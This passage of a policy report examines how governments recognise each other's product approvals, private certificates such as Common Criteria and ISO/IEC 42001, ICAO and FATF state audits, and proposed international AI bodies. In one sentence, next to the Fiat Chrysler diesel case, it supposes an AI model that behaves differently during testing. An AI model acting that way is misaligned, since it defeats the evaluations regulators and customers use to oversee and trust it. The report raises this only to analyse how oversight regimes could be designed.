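| Telecommunications equipment | Tests and certificates against the importer's rules | Operated after a two-year transition |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Tests and certificates against the importer's rules | Operated after a two-year transition |
| Recreational boats | Certificates against the importer's rules | Operated after an 18-month transition |
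| Electrical safety | Tests and certificates against the importer's rules | Never operated as planned |
| Medical devices | Factory quality reports and evaluations of some devices | Never operated as planned |
| Drug manufacturing | Factory inspections | Stalled, then began operating in revised form in 2017 |

Telecommunications regulators on both sides already accepted the use of private certification bodies, so they could add foreign ones without changing much. But the benefit to American exporters soon shrank. From 2000, the EU let manufacturers declare for themselves that most telecoms equipment complied, so many no longer needed a certificate. A government can sometimes help foreign suppliers more by simplifying its own procedure than by recognising another country's.

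#### Drug inspections, two decades later

Medicine regulators inspect factories to check, for instance, that staff prevent contamination and keep accurate records. Under the 1998 annex, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European inspectorates were to assess each other over three years and then rely on each other's inspections. The FDA had to assess a separate authority in each of the EU's 15 member states at the time. It had not finished when the three years ended in 2001, and the annex stalled.

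By the 2010s, both sides had a stronger reason to cooperate. More drugs and ingredients came from factories in Asia, and inspectors who repeated each other's visits in Europe and America had less time to inspect those factories. In 2012, Congress expressly allowed the FDA to rely on a foreign authority's inspections if the FDA found that authority capable of meeting American standards.

The regulators then assessed each other in much more detail. From 2014, FDA staff observed European auditors as they examined national inspectorates. The FDA also reviewed those inspectorates' laws, training, conflict-of-interest rules and inspection reports. Recognition began in November 2017 with eight member states, and the FDA added others as it completed its reviews. It recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28 member states at that time, in July 2019. In 2023, the two sides extended the arrangement to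 veterinary medicines.

The revised annex differed from the original in ways that probably helped. It started with the authorities that were ready, so one weak or slow inspectorate could not hold up the rest. Each side also kept the right to do its own inspections. Recognition covers only factory inspections, and American and European regulators still decide separately whether to approve each medicine.

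The original failure supports the view that regulators need confidence in each other's competence. In 2001 that confidence was missing, and the FDA also had less clear legal authority and less to gain from saving inspectors' time than it did later. AI regulators that want to share audits would similarly need staff and legal powers for the task, and a reason to spend months assessing another agency.

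### When recognition breaks down

Governments also need requirements that are similar enough to compare, tolerable consequences if the other side makes a mistake, and a way to withdraw recognition. In *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005), Kalypso Nicolaïdis and Gregory Shaffer describe successful recognition as something regulators must keep managing after signing an agreement.

The electrical safety annex failed largely because the two systems relied on different kinds of proof. As with the kettle, Europe generally accepted the maker's own declaration. In the United States, the workplace safety agency required independent laboratories to certify many products used at work, and it insisted on judging those laboratories itself. American exporters already had easy access to Europe, so the United States also had little to gain by giving way. In 2010, the agency declined to start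 work on a rule that would have let manufacturers declare compliance themselves.

By contrast, a separate 2004 agreement between the United States and the EU on marine equipment did take effect. It let each side accept the other's approvals for items such as compasses and certain fire-safety products, because both based their requirements on the same international maritime rules.

The risk from a single mistake depends on how widely the approved product spreads and how quickly someone notices the fault. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unauthorised industrial silicone while holding a certificate from a German assessment body. That certificate supported the CE mark, which allowed the company to sell the implants across the European market. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the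 implants. The FDA had inspected the factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about manufacturing failures with a different type of implant. That inspection did not reveal the later fraud, but it shows that a second regulator can find important problems.

Governments can limit this risk by restricting how many products they accept. Under its trade agreement with the United States, South Korea let each manufacturer import up to 25,000 American cars a year that met American instead of Korean safety standards. It later raised the limit to 50,000 and in November 2025 agreed to abolish it. A regulator could similarly accept a foreign AI approval for a limited trial before allowing general use.

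Countries can, however, recognise each other's approvals even when the stakes are high. Aviation authorities rely heavily on each other's aircraft certification, even though an error can kill hundreds of people. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and then European countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The European aviation regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft return to service. Regulators have kept recognising each other's approvals partly because they could stop relying on one when they lost confidence in it.

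European car regulators had less freedom in a dispute over diesel emissions. In 2016, Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of using software that switched off emissions controls after about 22 minutes, shortly after a standard test would have ended. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed. Germany could not cancel the Italian approvals itself, so it asked the European Commission to mediate. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy in 2017. A reform that took effect in 2020 gave the Commission power to test cars and order recalls across the EU.

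A frontier AI service could combine several of these problems. If many countries accepted one faulty approval of the same model, the fault could reach all of their users at once. A model that behaved differently during testing would be as hard to assess as the diesel software. But suspending the service could be faster than a recall, because the provider could block it in a country within hours. Governments might still hesitate if hospitals or banks depended on it. A recognition agreement could give them less drastic options, such as stopping new sign-ups or going back to the previous approved version while they investigate.

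## Certificates for software, online services and AI management

A company can use a private certificate to persuade a foreign customer even when their governments do not recognise each other's approvals, as long as the customer trusts the issuer. Software makers and online services have relied on such certificates for decades, and AI developers have begun to obtain them too.

### The chain behind a certificate

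Suppose a bank in Brazil is considering an AI supplier in the United States, and the supplier shows it a certificate from DEKRA, a German testing and certification group. The bank probably can't judge DEKRA's auditors, so it relies on a chain of organisations that check each other.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. DEKRA's auditors check the supplier against this standard, and an accreditation body in turn checks DEKRA. In November 2025, the American accreditation body ANAB confirmed that DEKRA's US company was competent to certify to ISO/IEC 42001 (DEKRA, 2025). Accreditation bodies in different countries agree to accept each other's work, so a certificate backed by ANAB should be accepted in Brazil on the same terms as one backed by the Brazilian accreditation body.

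Two organisations used to run these international arrangements, ILAC mainly for laboratories and IAF for certifiers. A single body registered in New Zealand replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). In its peer evaluations, a team from other accreditation bodies visits each member and assesses it against the standard ISO/IEC 17011. The British accreditation body, UKAS, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

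### Where the chain can break

A certificate has little value if the standard sets the wrong requirements, even when the audit is done well. If a standard covers only paperwork, for example, a company could pass the audit while selling a poor product.

Auditors may also skip their work. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the certifier, which therefore has a reason to be quick and agreeable. TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, promised to recheck its clients every year. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Visitors to those websites had no practical way to tell which seals were based on a recent check. The FTC (2015) settled the case with an order prohibiting TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

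An accreditation body is supposed to catch such failures, but it reviews only a sample of a certifier's audits. A certifier can also avoid this supervision, because anyone may sell certificates of conformity with an ISO standard without accreditation, and ISO does not issue certificates itself. The Brazilian bank would therefore have to look for the accreditation body's symbol on the certificate, since a company can be described as "ISO certified" even if nobody has checked its auditor.

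At the international level, the evaluators come from bodies that will later face evaluation themselves. This gives them expertise but could make them lenient, although one lax member damages the reputation of all the others. More importantly, the arrangement does not bind governments, so acceptance "everywhere" can exclude a large market. For example, the American workplace safety agency insisted on judging laboratories itself, which contributed to the failure of the electrical annex of the US–EU agreement.

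Coverage also varies by subject. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that the accreditation networks still had to be extended to AI. Their study, funded by Google's philanthropic arm, appeared in the same month as DEKRA's accreditation, so national bodies had started this work. A foreign buyer would still need to check that the international arrangement covered the certificate.

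### Common Criteria and the retreat of 2014

The Common Criteria arrangement is the closest precedent for recognising tests of software across borders. The governments of some thirty states accept security certificates issued under it for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. About half of these states can also issue certificates. Russia and China do not take part.

The maker of a firewall first writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product should withstand and the functions that counter them. A licensed laboratory studies the design, repeats some of the maker's tests and tries to break in. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The participating states also send experts to check how each other's certification bodies supervise an evaluation.

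Certificates traditionally named one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more deeply, for example by looking at detailed designs and source code. It does not mean that the product resists stronger attacks, because the maker may have claimed protection against only weak ones. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the evaluation used requirements meant for settings with cooperative users and no determined attackers, unlike the internet.

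Governments originally recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. Under a revised arrangement that took effect in September 2014, they recognise most certificates only up to EAL2. They still recognise certificates up to EAL4 if the evaluation follows a *collaborative protection profile*, a shared list of requirements and tests for one type of product. Makers, laboratories and government agencies from several countries write these profiles together.

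The participating governments wanted evaluations that were comparable, repeatable and affordable. Under the old system, two firewalls with EAL4 certificates might have met different security requirements, and two laboratories might have tested the same requirement in different ways. Evaluations at that level could also take so long that the maker released a new version before the certificate was issued. Common profiles address the first two problems, and a fixed list of tests can shorten an evaluation.

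The change had drawbacks. Profiles exist for only some types of product, such as network devices and disk encryption, and each takes years of committee work. The maker of a product without a profile can still pay for an EAL4 evaluation, but other participants are only required to recognise it as EAL2. A smaller group of European countries with large smart-card industries had worked together on that technology for years, and they kept a separate agreement that recognised much higher levels. The EU has since created its own scheme to replace that agreement.

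Even a deep evaluation can miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers led by a Czech university found that a software library in Infineon security chips produced encryption keys that attackers could work out. Chips with the library held high-level Common Criteria certificates. Estonia had used these chips in its national identity cards and had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards.

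#### What happens after an update

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in a stated configuration. When the maker changes the product, it can send the certification body an analysis of how the change affects security. If the body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. A major change requires a new evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results. Certificates now normally expire after five years, even if the product stays the same, because methods of attack improve.

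When a maker releases an urgent security fix, customers who install it may be running a version that nobody has certified. Sensible customers install it anyway, because waiting would leave them with a flaw that attackers know about. The product in use therefore often differs from the certified version.

An AI service would have the same difficulty more often, because its provider may update it frequently and, as with automated driving, cannot easily predict what retraining will change. The history of the profiles is more encouraging, and suggests that governments could begin by agreeing on tests for one narrow type of AI product, instead of recognising each other's general judgements about whether a model is safe.

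### Privacy certificates for companies

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system certifies companies that move personal data between countries. APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies, created the original version in 2011. The participating economies set up a separate Global CBPR Forum in 2022 so that jurisdictions outside the region could join. The Global CBPR Forum began issuing certificates in June 2025.

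A payroll company in Singapore, for example, would first compare its privacy practices with 50 requirements and submit the results to an *accountability agent*, a certifier approved by the Forum. The agent checks the company's answers and, where necessary, helps it meet the requirements, according to CIPL's *Global CBPR & Global PRP Systems Playbook* (2026). CIPL, a think tank funded by companies and a law firm, supports the system. The company must renew its certificate every year, and the certificate can also cover subsidiaries that follow the same privacy policy.

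The agent both advises companies and certifies them, which is a weakness. Certifiers of ISO management systems may not advise their clients, because they would be judging their own advice. But the agent's help makes certification easier for small companies without privacy staff, which CIPL presents as one of the system's main benefits.

Certified companies may display a mark and appear in a public directory, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *The Global CBPR and Global PRP System are now live* (2025). A related certificate covers companies that handle data on behalf of others, as many AI services do for business customers.

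#### Members and certified firms

The Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* page lists ten members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei), the United States and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data protection law. Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom are associates, which can attend meetings but not take part in decisions.

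About 100 companies held certificates at the launch in June 2025, covering more than 2,000 entities. According to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026), the number of companies grew by 30% in nine months, which makes about 130. This is very few for a system that began in 2011. By comparison, organisations held 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

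Limited legal benefits probably explain part of the difference. The Forum's report lists only the Dubai centre, Japan, Singapore and Bermuda as having recognised the certificate as a legal basis for sending data abroad. Companies must still obey any stricter local law, so elsewhere the certificate mainly helps reassure customers.

#### Enforcement and critics

Each member of the Global CBPR Forum must have a public authority that can enforce privacy law. The Forum's *Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement* lets these authorities share information and ask each other for help, but cooperation is voluntary. If a certified company in Singapore mishandled an Australian's data, the Australian regulator could ask its Singaporean counterpart to investigate but could not require it to do so.

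The FTC has acted against companies that falsely claimed to hold the earlier APEC certificate, including three in 2017. Cases in which an authority punished a certified company for breaking the requirements are harder to find. The Forum's list of authorities still names Mexico's data protection institute, which the Mexican government dissolved in March 2025. TRUSTe became the APEC system's first accountability agent in 2013, the year before the FTC announced its case over the older privacy seals.

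In *Global CBPRs*, the legal scholar Greenleaf described the new system as a repackaged version of the APEC one with few visible differences. The European Commission had already rejected the APEC system as a way to protect European data that companies send on from Japan. In its decision on Japanese privacy law, which JD Supra quotes, the Commission called the system's protection "clearly of a lower level".

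The Global CBPR Forum has since raised its requirements. There will be 57 from April 2027, according to its *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System*. The additions cover sensitive data, children's data, risk assessment and notifying people after a data breach. Companies move to the new list when they next renew their certification, so for up to a year two companies could display the same mark after meeting different requirements.

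Yang's *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws* is more favourable, describing the mix of non-binding rules, private certifiers and public regulators as a new way to bring data transfer laws closer together. The system shows that governments with quite different privacy laws can agree on one certificate, but they have been slower to give it legal effect, and companies have been slow to apply.

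### A crosswalk, row by row

A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. A company can use it to see how much of its work for one certificate will count towards a second. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024) compares the CBPR system with certification under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The table below condenses that comparison and adds a judgement on each match.

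| Topic | GDPR certification | Global CBPR | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Measures that fit the risk, with extra ones if local law weakens protection | Measures that fit the risk | Good |
| Information for individuals | Before or when the company collects data | The same, with different exceptions | Good |
| Complaints | Company must have a procedure | Company must have a procedure | Good |
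| Legal remedies | Individuals can go to European regulators and courts | Certifier offers dispute resolution; other remedies depend on local law | Partial |
| Government requests for data | Company must inform the exporter, review the request and challenge it if necessary | Company must have a procedure and train its staff | Weak |
| Data breaches | Company must notify regulators and individuals | No duty in 2024; a process for notifying individuals from 2027 | Partial from 2027 |
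| Storage | No longer than necessary | No rule on when to delete data | None |
| Automated decisions | Only under certain conditions, with safeguards such as human intervention | No requirement | None |

The two certificates match well on the everyday practices of a careful company, so a company with a good complaints procedure can use it for both. Rights that depend on a particular country's courts or limit its government are much harder to carry over, because a company cannot create them by changing its procedures.

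A simpler crosswalk that recorded only whether each system covers a topic could mislead. In the row on government requests, it would show a match because both systems have a rule, but a company could satisfy the CBPR rule with a procedure for handing over whatever the police asked for. The last row would matter most to the Canadian company that ranks job applicants, because its service exists to make or influence automated decisions.

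The result of a crosswalk also depends on which framework it starts from. CIPL (2026) found that more than 70% of the revised CBPR requirements align with the GDPR, but a certified company could still have done less than 70% of the work for GDPR compliance. If a short framework had ten requirements and a long one had those ten plus ninety others, every requirement in the short one would have a match, but together they would cover only a tenth of the long one. When CIPL (2026) started from the GDPR instead, it found gaps on data portability, automated decisions, privacy by design and passing data on to further recipients.

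The G7 regulators said their comparison was not meant to lead to mutual recognition. A company can use a crosswalk to see what evidence it can reuse, but only the body that runs the second scheme can decide to accept that evidence.

#### Crosswalks for AI frameworks

In 2023, Singapore and the US standards agency NIST jointly published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Faveri and colleagues, who want standards bodies to produce official or authoritative crosswalks between AI rules, found none. Their finding is too broad for voluntary frameworks but more accurate for binding laws, where companies most need an authoritative answer.

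Fairness, for example, appears to match well in the AI Verify crosswalk. Both frameworks include evaluating a system for bias and documenting the results. AI Verify also supplies software that can compare a model's error rates for men and women, while NIST's framework leaves the choice of measurement to the company. The Canadian company could therefore add an AI Verify report to its NIST file, but that file alone might not contain the figures a Singaporean customer expected.

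Neither framework sets an acceptable difference in error rates, so a crosswalk can show that both call for measuring it but cannot supply a pass mark. AI Verify's original software also could not test chatbots, so the frameworks matched even less closely for the most general models until Singapore released a separate tool for testing them.

In 2011, the European Commission recommended a definition of nanomaterials, but no standard methods existed for checking whether a material met it. A separate research project, NanoDefine, then had to develop them (Faveri et al.). Similarly, a crosswalk of AI laws that matched words such as "robust" or "high-risk" without common tests would leave those tests to be developed later.

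### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations that develop, supply or use AI. They must set a policy, assess risks and possible effects on people, give staff clear responsibilities, and correct problems they find. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. Each organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify any it leaves out.

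If the Canadian company applied for a certificate, an auditor would first read its policies and then check whether staff followed them. The auditor might choose the latest update to the ranking service and ask who had approved it, whether anyone had assessed its effects on applicants, and what the company had done about complaints. Shorter surveillance audits normally follow each year, with full recertification in the third year.

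The rules for certifiers came later, in July 2025, with ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO (2025), it covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, remote audits and the suspension of certificates, among other topics. It also has a mandatory annex on audit time, which should make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering unreasonably short audits. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, cites the newness of this market as a reason for setting specific competence criteria. ISO notes that accreditation bodies can also use the standard to assess certifiers.

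#### Who holds a certificate

Amazon's cloud business received an accredited certificate in November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. It covered four named services, according to AWS, and an auditor found no problems at the first surveillance audit a year later. One of the four, Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate concerns Amazon's management of the service, so a customer cannot assume that each of those developers has passed an audit.

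Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. KPMG International, part of the accounting and consulting group, followed in December 2025, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States (KPMG (2025)). An AI developer and a consultancy that mainly uses AI can therefore hold certificates to the same standard, although their auditors would have examined very different activities. Global STD's summary of the ISO survey covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, so the total number of certificates is unclear.

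#### What the certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show how a model behaves. An auditor may check that the Canadian company tests its ranking service for bias, and may read the results, but does not normally repeat the tests or set the acceptable score. Two companies could earn certificates even if one's model invented facts far more often than the other's. The certificate also would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because finding that out requires testing the model's capabilities.

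Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, made a similar point about standards in general at a 2026 conference, saying that they "tell you what good looks like" but not how to measure it (White (2026), in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, place standard assessment procedures in a separate layer between the standards and the tools that carry out the tests. Some procedures exist for narrower systems, including ISO/IEC documents on measuring how accurately a model classifies items and on testing the robustness of neural networks. But Agarwal and Nene found gaps even in fairness, a well-studied subject, and larger ones in incident reporting.

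A management certificate can still be informative to a customer, because a company that records its tests, names the people responsible and follows up complaints is more likely to notice when a model goes wrong. The certificate can also remain valid after a model is replaced, since a new version does not automatically invalidate an audit of the company's release procedures.

#### The EU's different requirement

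Much of the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires resembles ISO/IEC 42001, including documented responsibilities, data management and risk handling. The Commission objected to using the international standard partly because of the meaning of "risk".

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the organisation's own goals or a missed opportunity, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company that worried mainly about losing customers could treat wrongly rejecting a small group of job applicants as a minor business risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would require it to assess the effects on those people, but would largely let it decide which risks to accept. Under the Act, the company has to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level, and a regulator can disagree with its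 judgement.

Article 17 also requires the provider to have procedures for the conformity assessment of each high-risk system, for monitoring it after sale and for reporting serious incidents to public authorities. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover only the parts of a company that were put forward for audit. A certified company could reuse its training records, document controls and some of its risk files for the EU, but it would have to add the legal duties and check that the audit covered every high-risk system.

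Faveri and colleagues propose giving AI suppliers two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product. They hope the certificates could also help companies meet requirements such as those behind the CE mark, and they want governments to encourage demand by favouring certified systems when they buy AI. Because of the Commission's objections, the management certificate would first need EU additions. The product certificate would be harder to set up, because its designers would have to agree on the tests and decide, as Common Criteria certifiers do, which updates require a new evaluation.

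## Checking whether states apply the common rules

A country may have good rules but too few inspectors to enforce them, and a foreign government that accepts its approvals is then relying on weak checks. International bodies in aviation and finance therefore audit states as well as writing rules for them. They check whether a country has adopted the common rules, employs people who can apply them and acts when something goes wrong. A poor result can hurt every airline or bank in the country, including the well-run ones. Researchers have proposed a similar system for AI, in which certified countries would refuse to trade in AI with uncertified ones.

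### Aviation safety audits

ICAO has audited its member states' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation, but do not approve individual aircraft. They might ask whether the national authority has enough qualified inspectors, or whether it makes airlines correct the faults inspectors find. According to the law firm Deneys, a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies.

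That is close to the world average, which was 70.4% in April 2026, according to African Pilot (2026). ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average of 68.67% for its audit work from 2022 to 2024. Countries did worst in three areas that depend more on money and persistence than on legislation: resolving known safety problems (57.14%), monitoring licence holders (63.07%) and having qualified technical staff (63.21%).

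Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page, but the scores are a crude guide to risk. Every audit question counts equally, so a country could score 90% and still have a dangerous gap. Scores can also be out of date. Nigeria's rose from 70.23% to 91.45% in April 2026, after ICAO checked how the country had dealt with earlier findings. Such a check concentrates on past failures, so ICAO learns little about whether areas that passed the previous audit have since got worse.

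ICAO carried out 20 audits and other activities in 2025 and postponed seven more, according to *Insight* (2026), the newsletter of its audit programme. Even if all 20 had been full audits, ICAO would need almost ten years at that rate to reach all 193 members. The official who oversees the programme said that ICAO needed to explore time limits for old results. An audit of an AI regulator would probably go out of date faster than an aviation audit.

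### What follows a serious finding

For most findings, the country writes a correction plan and ICAO later checks the evidence, on site or from documents. ICAO raises a *significant safety concern* if a country lets an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk. The country first gets a short time to respond. If it does not fix the problem, ICAO tells the other member states and, about three months later, the public.

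Thailand went through this process in 2015, after auditors found serious faults in the way it certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published a red flag against the country in June. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand, which barred its airlines from starting new services to the United States. The EU considered the same evidence and did not ban any Thai airline. Thailand then recertified its airlines under stricter procedures, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

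ICAO cannot ground an airline. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that other states give its standards force by deciding who may enter their airspace. The FAA runs its own assessments of foreign regulators against ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. In shipping, similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or refuse ships from those that fall short.

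### Money-laundering evaluations and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) applies the method to finance, since money can cross borders as easily as AI services. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but some 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations, and its regional partner bodies evaluate most of them.

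In a *mutual evaluation*, experts from other countries study a country's laws and then visit. They rate the written rules and the results separately, judging the results against 11 outcomes. A country could be rated well for a law that lets courts seize criminal money, but poorly for results because its courts rarely use that law.

Countries with serious weaknesses usually get a year to improve. If they do not make enough progress, FATF may put them on its "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines. Its "black list" is for the most serious cases and contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2025. FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but it does not call for special checks on countries on the grey list. Even so, banks often ask customers in grey-listed countries for more documents, charge them more or close their accounts.

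#### Effects on laws and capital flows

There is fairly good evidence that listing a country changes its laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF's standard. The threat of listing can be enough to change laws, as when South Africa passed two major laws in December 2022 to avoid the grey list. FATF still listed South Africa two months later and kept it on the list until October 2025, because FATF also wanted results such as more investigations of complex money laundering.

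Studies disagree about whether listing a country reduces the capital flowing into it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A 2016 study of bank payment messages by Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. But Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of the blacklisting of tax havens found no consistent effect on banking investment. Foreign direct investment in the United Arab Emirates rose while the country was on the grey list from 2022 to 2024.

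These results may be compatible. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may avoid for other reasons, so researchers struggle to isolate the effect of the list. A rich financial centre can probably cope with the extra checks better than a poor country that depends on a few foreign banks. Critics have long complained that the lists mainly affect poorer countries. In 2024 FATF changed its listing criteria to give priority to richer countries and those with large financial sectors.

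Powerful countries are harder to list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia too, but the members had not agreed by late 2025. An AI body that relied on its members' votes could have similar trouble acting against the United States or China.

### A proposal to certify states for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies or models. It would cover only civilian AI and focus on frontier models that could threaten public safety. The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators and companies. It would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them.

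Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified states, as well as goods that had used such AI anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other key inputs to uncertified states. If Canada lost its certificate, the Canadian company in the earlier examples could no longer sell its ranking service to European employers, however carefully it had tested the service. The company would then have a strong reason to press the Canadian government to fix the problem.

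The paper sketches licences that the standards might require. Developers would need one to train a model with more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

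Leaving inspections to national regulators would also protect commercial and military secrets. The United States would be unlikely to let an international team that might include Chinese inspectors study how OpenAI trains its models. But the standards might still reveal some secrets. For example, a sudden cut in the computing threshold could suggest that somebody had found a much more efficient way to train models. The authors suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but admit that other states might then find it less persuasive.

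#### Why a state would join

Suppose the rules would cost a country $1 billion a year. If its companies earn $500 million a year from AI sales to certified states, the country is better off staying out. If more states join and the sales at risk grow to $3 billion, it is better off complying. Each new member therefore increases the pressure on those still outside. The need for foreign chips adds to that pressure.

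Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of imposing sanctions. To address this, Trager and colleagues also propose that a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate. Enforcement would then be automatic unless a government acted to avoid it. They cite research finding that treaties with trade or financial enforcement are the most likely to achieve their aims.

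This would not entirely remove the political difficulty, because the organisation would still have to decide when to withdraw a certificate. Its members might hesitate if they knew that withdrawal would immediately cut off their own supplies.

#### If a leading AI state refuses

In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. If the United States refused to join while the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada became certified, those four would have to give up American models that their hospitals, banks and programmers use every day. The ban would also cover goods made with the help of those models, which could include a large share of modern software.

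American developers would lose a lot of income, but their customers might have no equally good replacement. Withholding chips would also be difficult, because American companies design most of the advanced ones. Those companies need equipment, components or manufacturing from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which would give these countries some leverage. But all four depend on the United States for their defence, and it could retaliate. The certified states would probably exempt American services, and other countries would then have less reason to accept the rules.

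The threat of further restrictions on advanced chips would have less force against China, which has a huge domestic market and has already faced such restrictions for years. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Certified states could ban businesses from using these models but could hardly stop people from downloading copies.

The incentive therefore works best on countries that need foreign markets and chips more than other countries need their AI. That describes most of the world, but not the two countries with the leading developers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge part of this weakness. They warn that if a key state left, it could set off a cascade that loosened the strict version of the agreement or made it collapse. They also note that the most powerful states broadly agree about aviation safety but have more divergent interests in AI.

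Certified states could limit the harm from a refusal by banning uncertified AI only in dangerous or sensitive uses. They could also judge companies separately from their governments. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 because it did not trust their regulator, but readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and three others in 2009 after checking them. An American AI developer could similarly accept foreign audits to keep its European customers. This would protect those customers better than a general exemption, but it would give the US government less reason to join.

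### Other designs for an international AI body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies, only one of which might check compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

| Body | Main task | Would it check compliance? | Main difficulty |
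|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | No | Limited research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Set standards and help states apply them | Possibly | Persuading states to join and keeping up with AI |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Spread access to advanced AI | No | Preventing misuse and reaching countries without infrastructure |
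| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Carry out joint safety research | No | Getting access to companies' models |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Monitor national rules and share benefits | Yes, eventually with data-centre inspections | Relies on control of chips |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Certify states | Yes | A leading state may stay out |

Belfield would start with the existing network of government AI safety institutes and add monitoring and trial inspections later. A separate agreement would stop a state from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified that state's rules. Officials could enforce this with a registry of chips, random audits and eventually security features on the chips. This would be easier than a ban on AI products, because chips are physical goods and few companies make them. Belfield notes that many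 steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, fewer than for any of the nuclear goods that governments control.

The plan assumes that better AI will continue to need much more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites. The plan also relies heavily on the United States, which would lead a joint frontier AI project with its allies. It offers a way to pressure other countries, but little leverage over an American government that refused to take part.

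Rivals might also see the agency as a way to keep them behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep the weapons from others. On this view, China would join an AI agency only if it saw the restrictions as serving its own security.

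#### Whether to centralise

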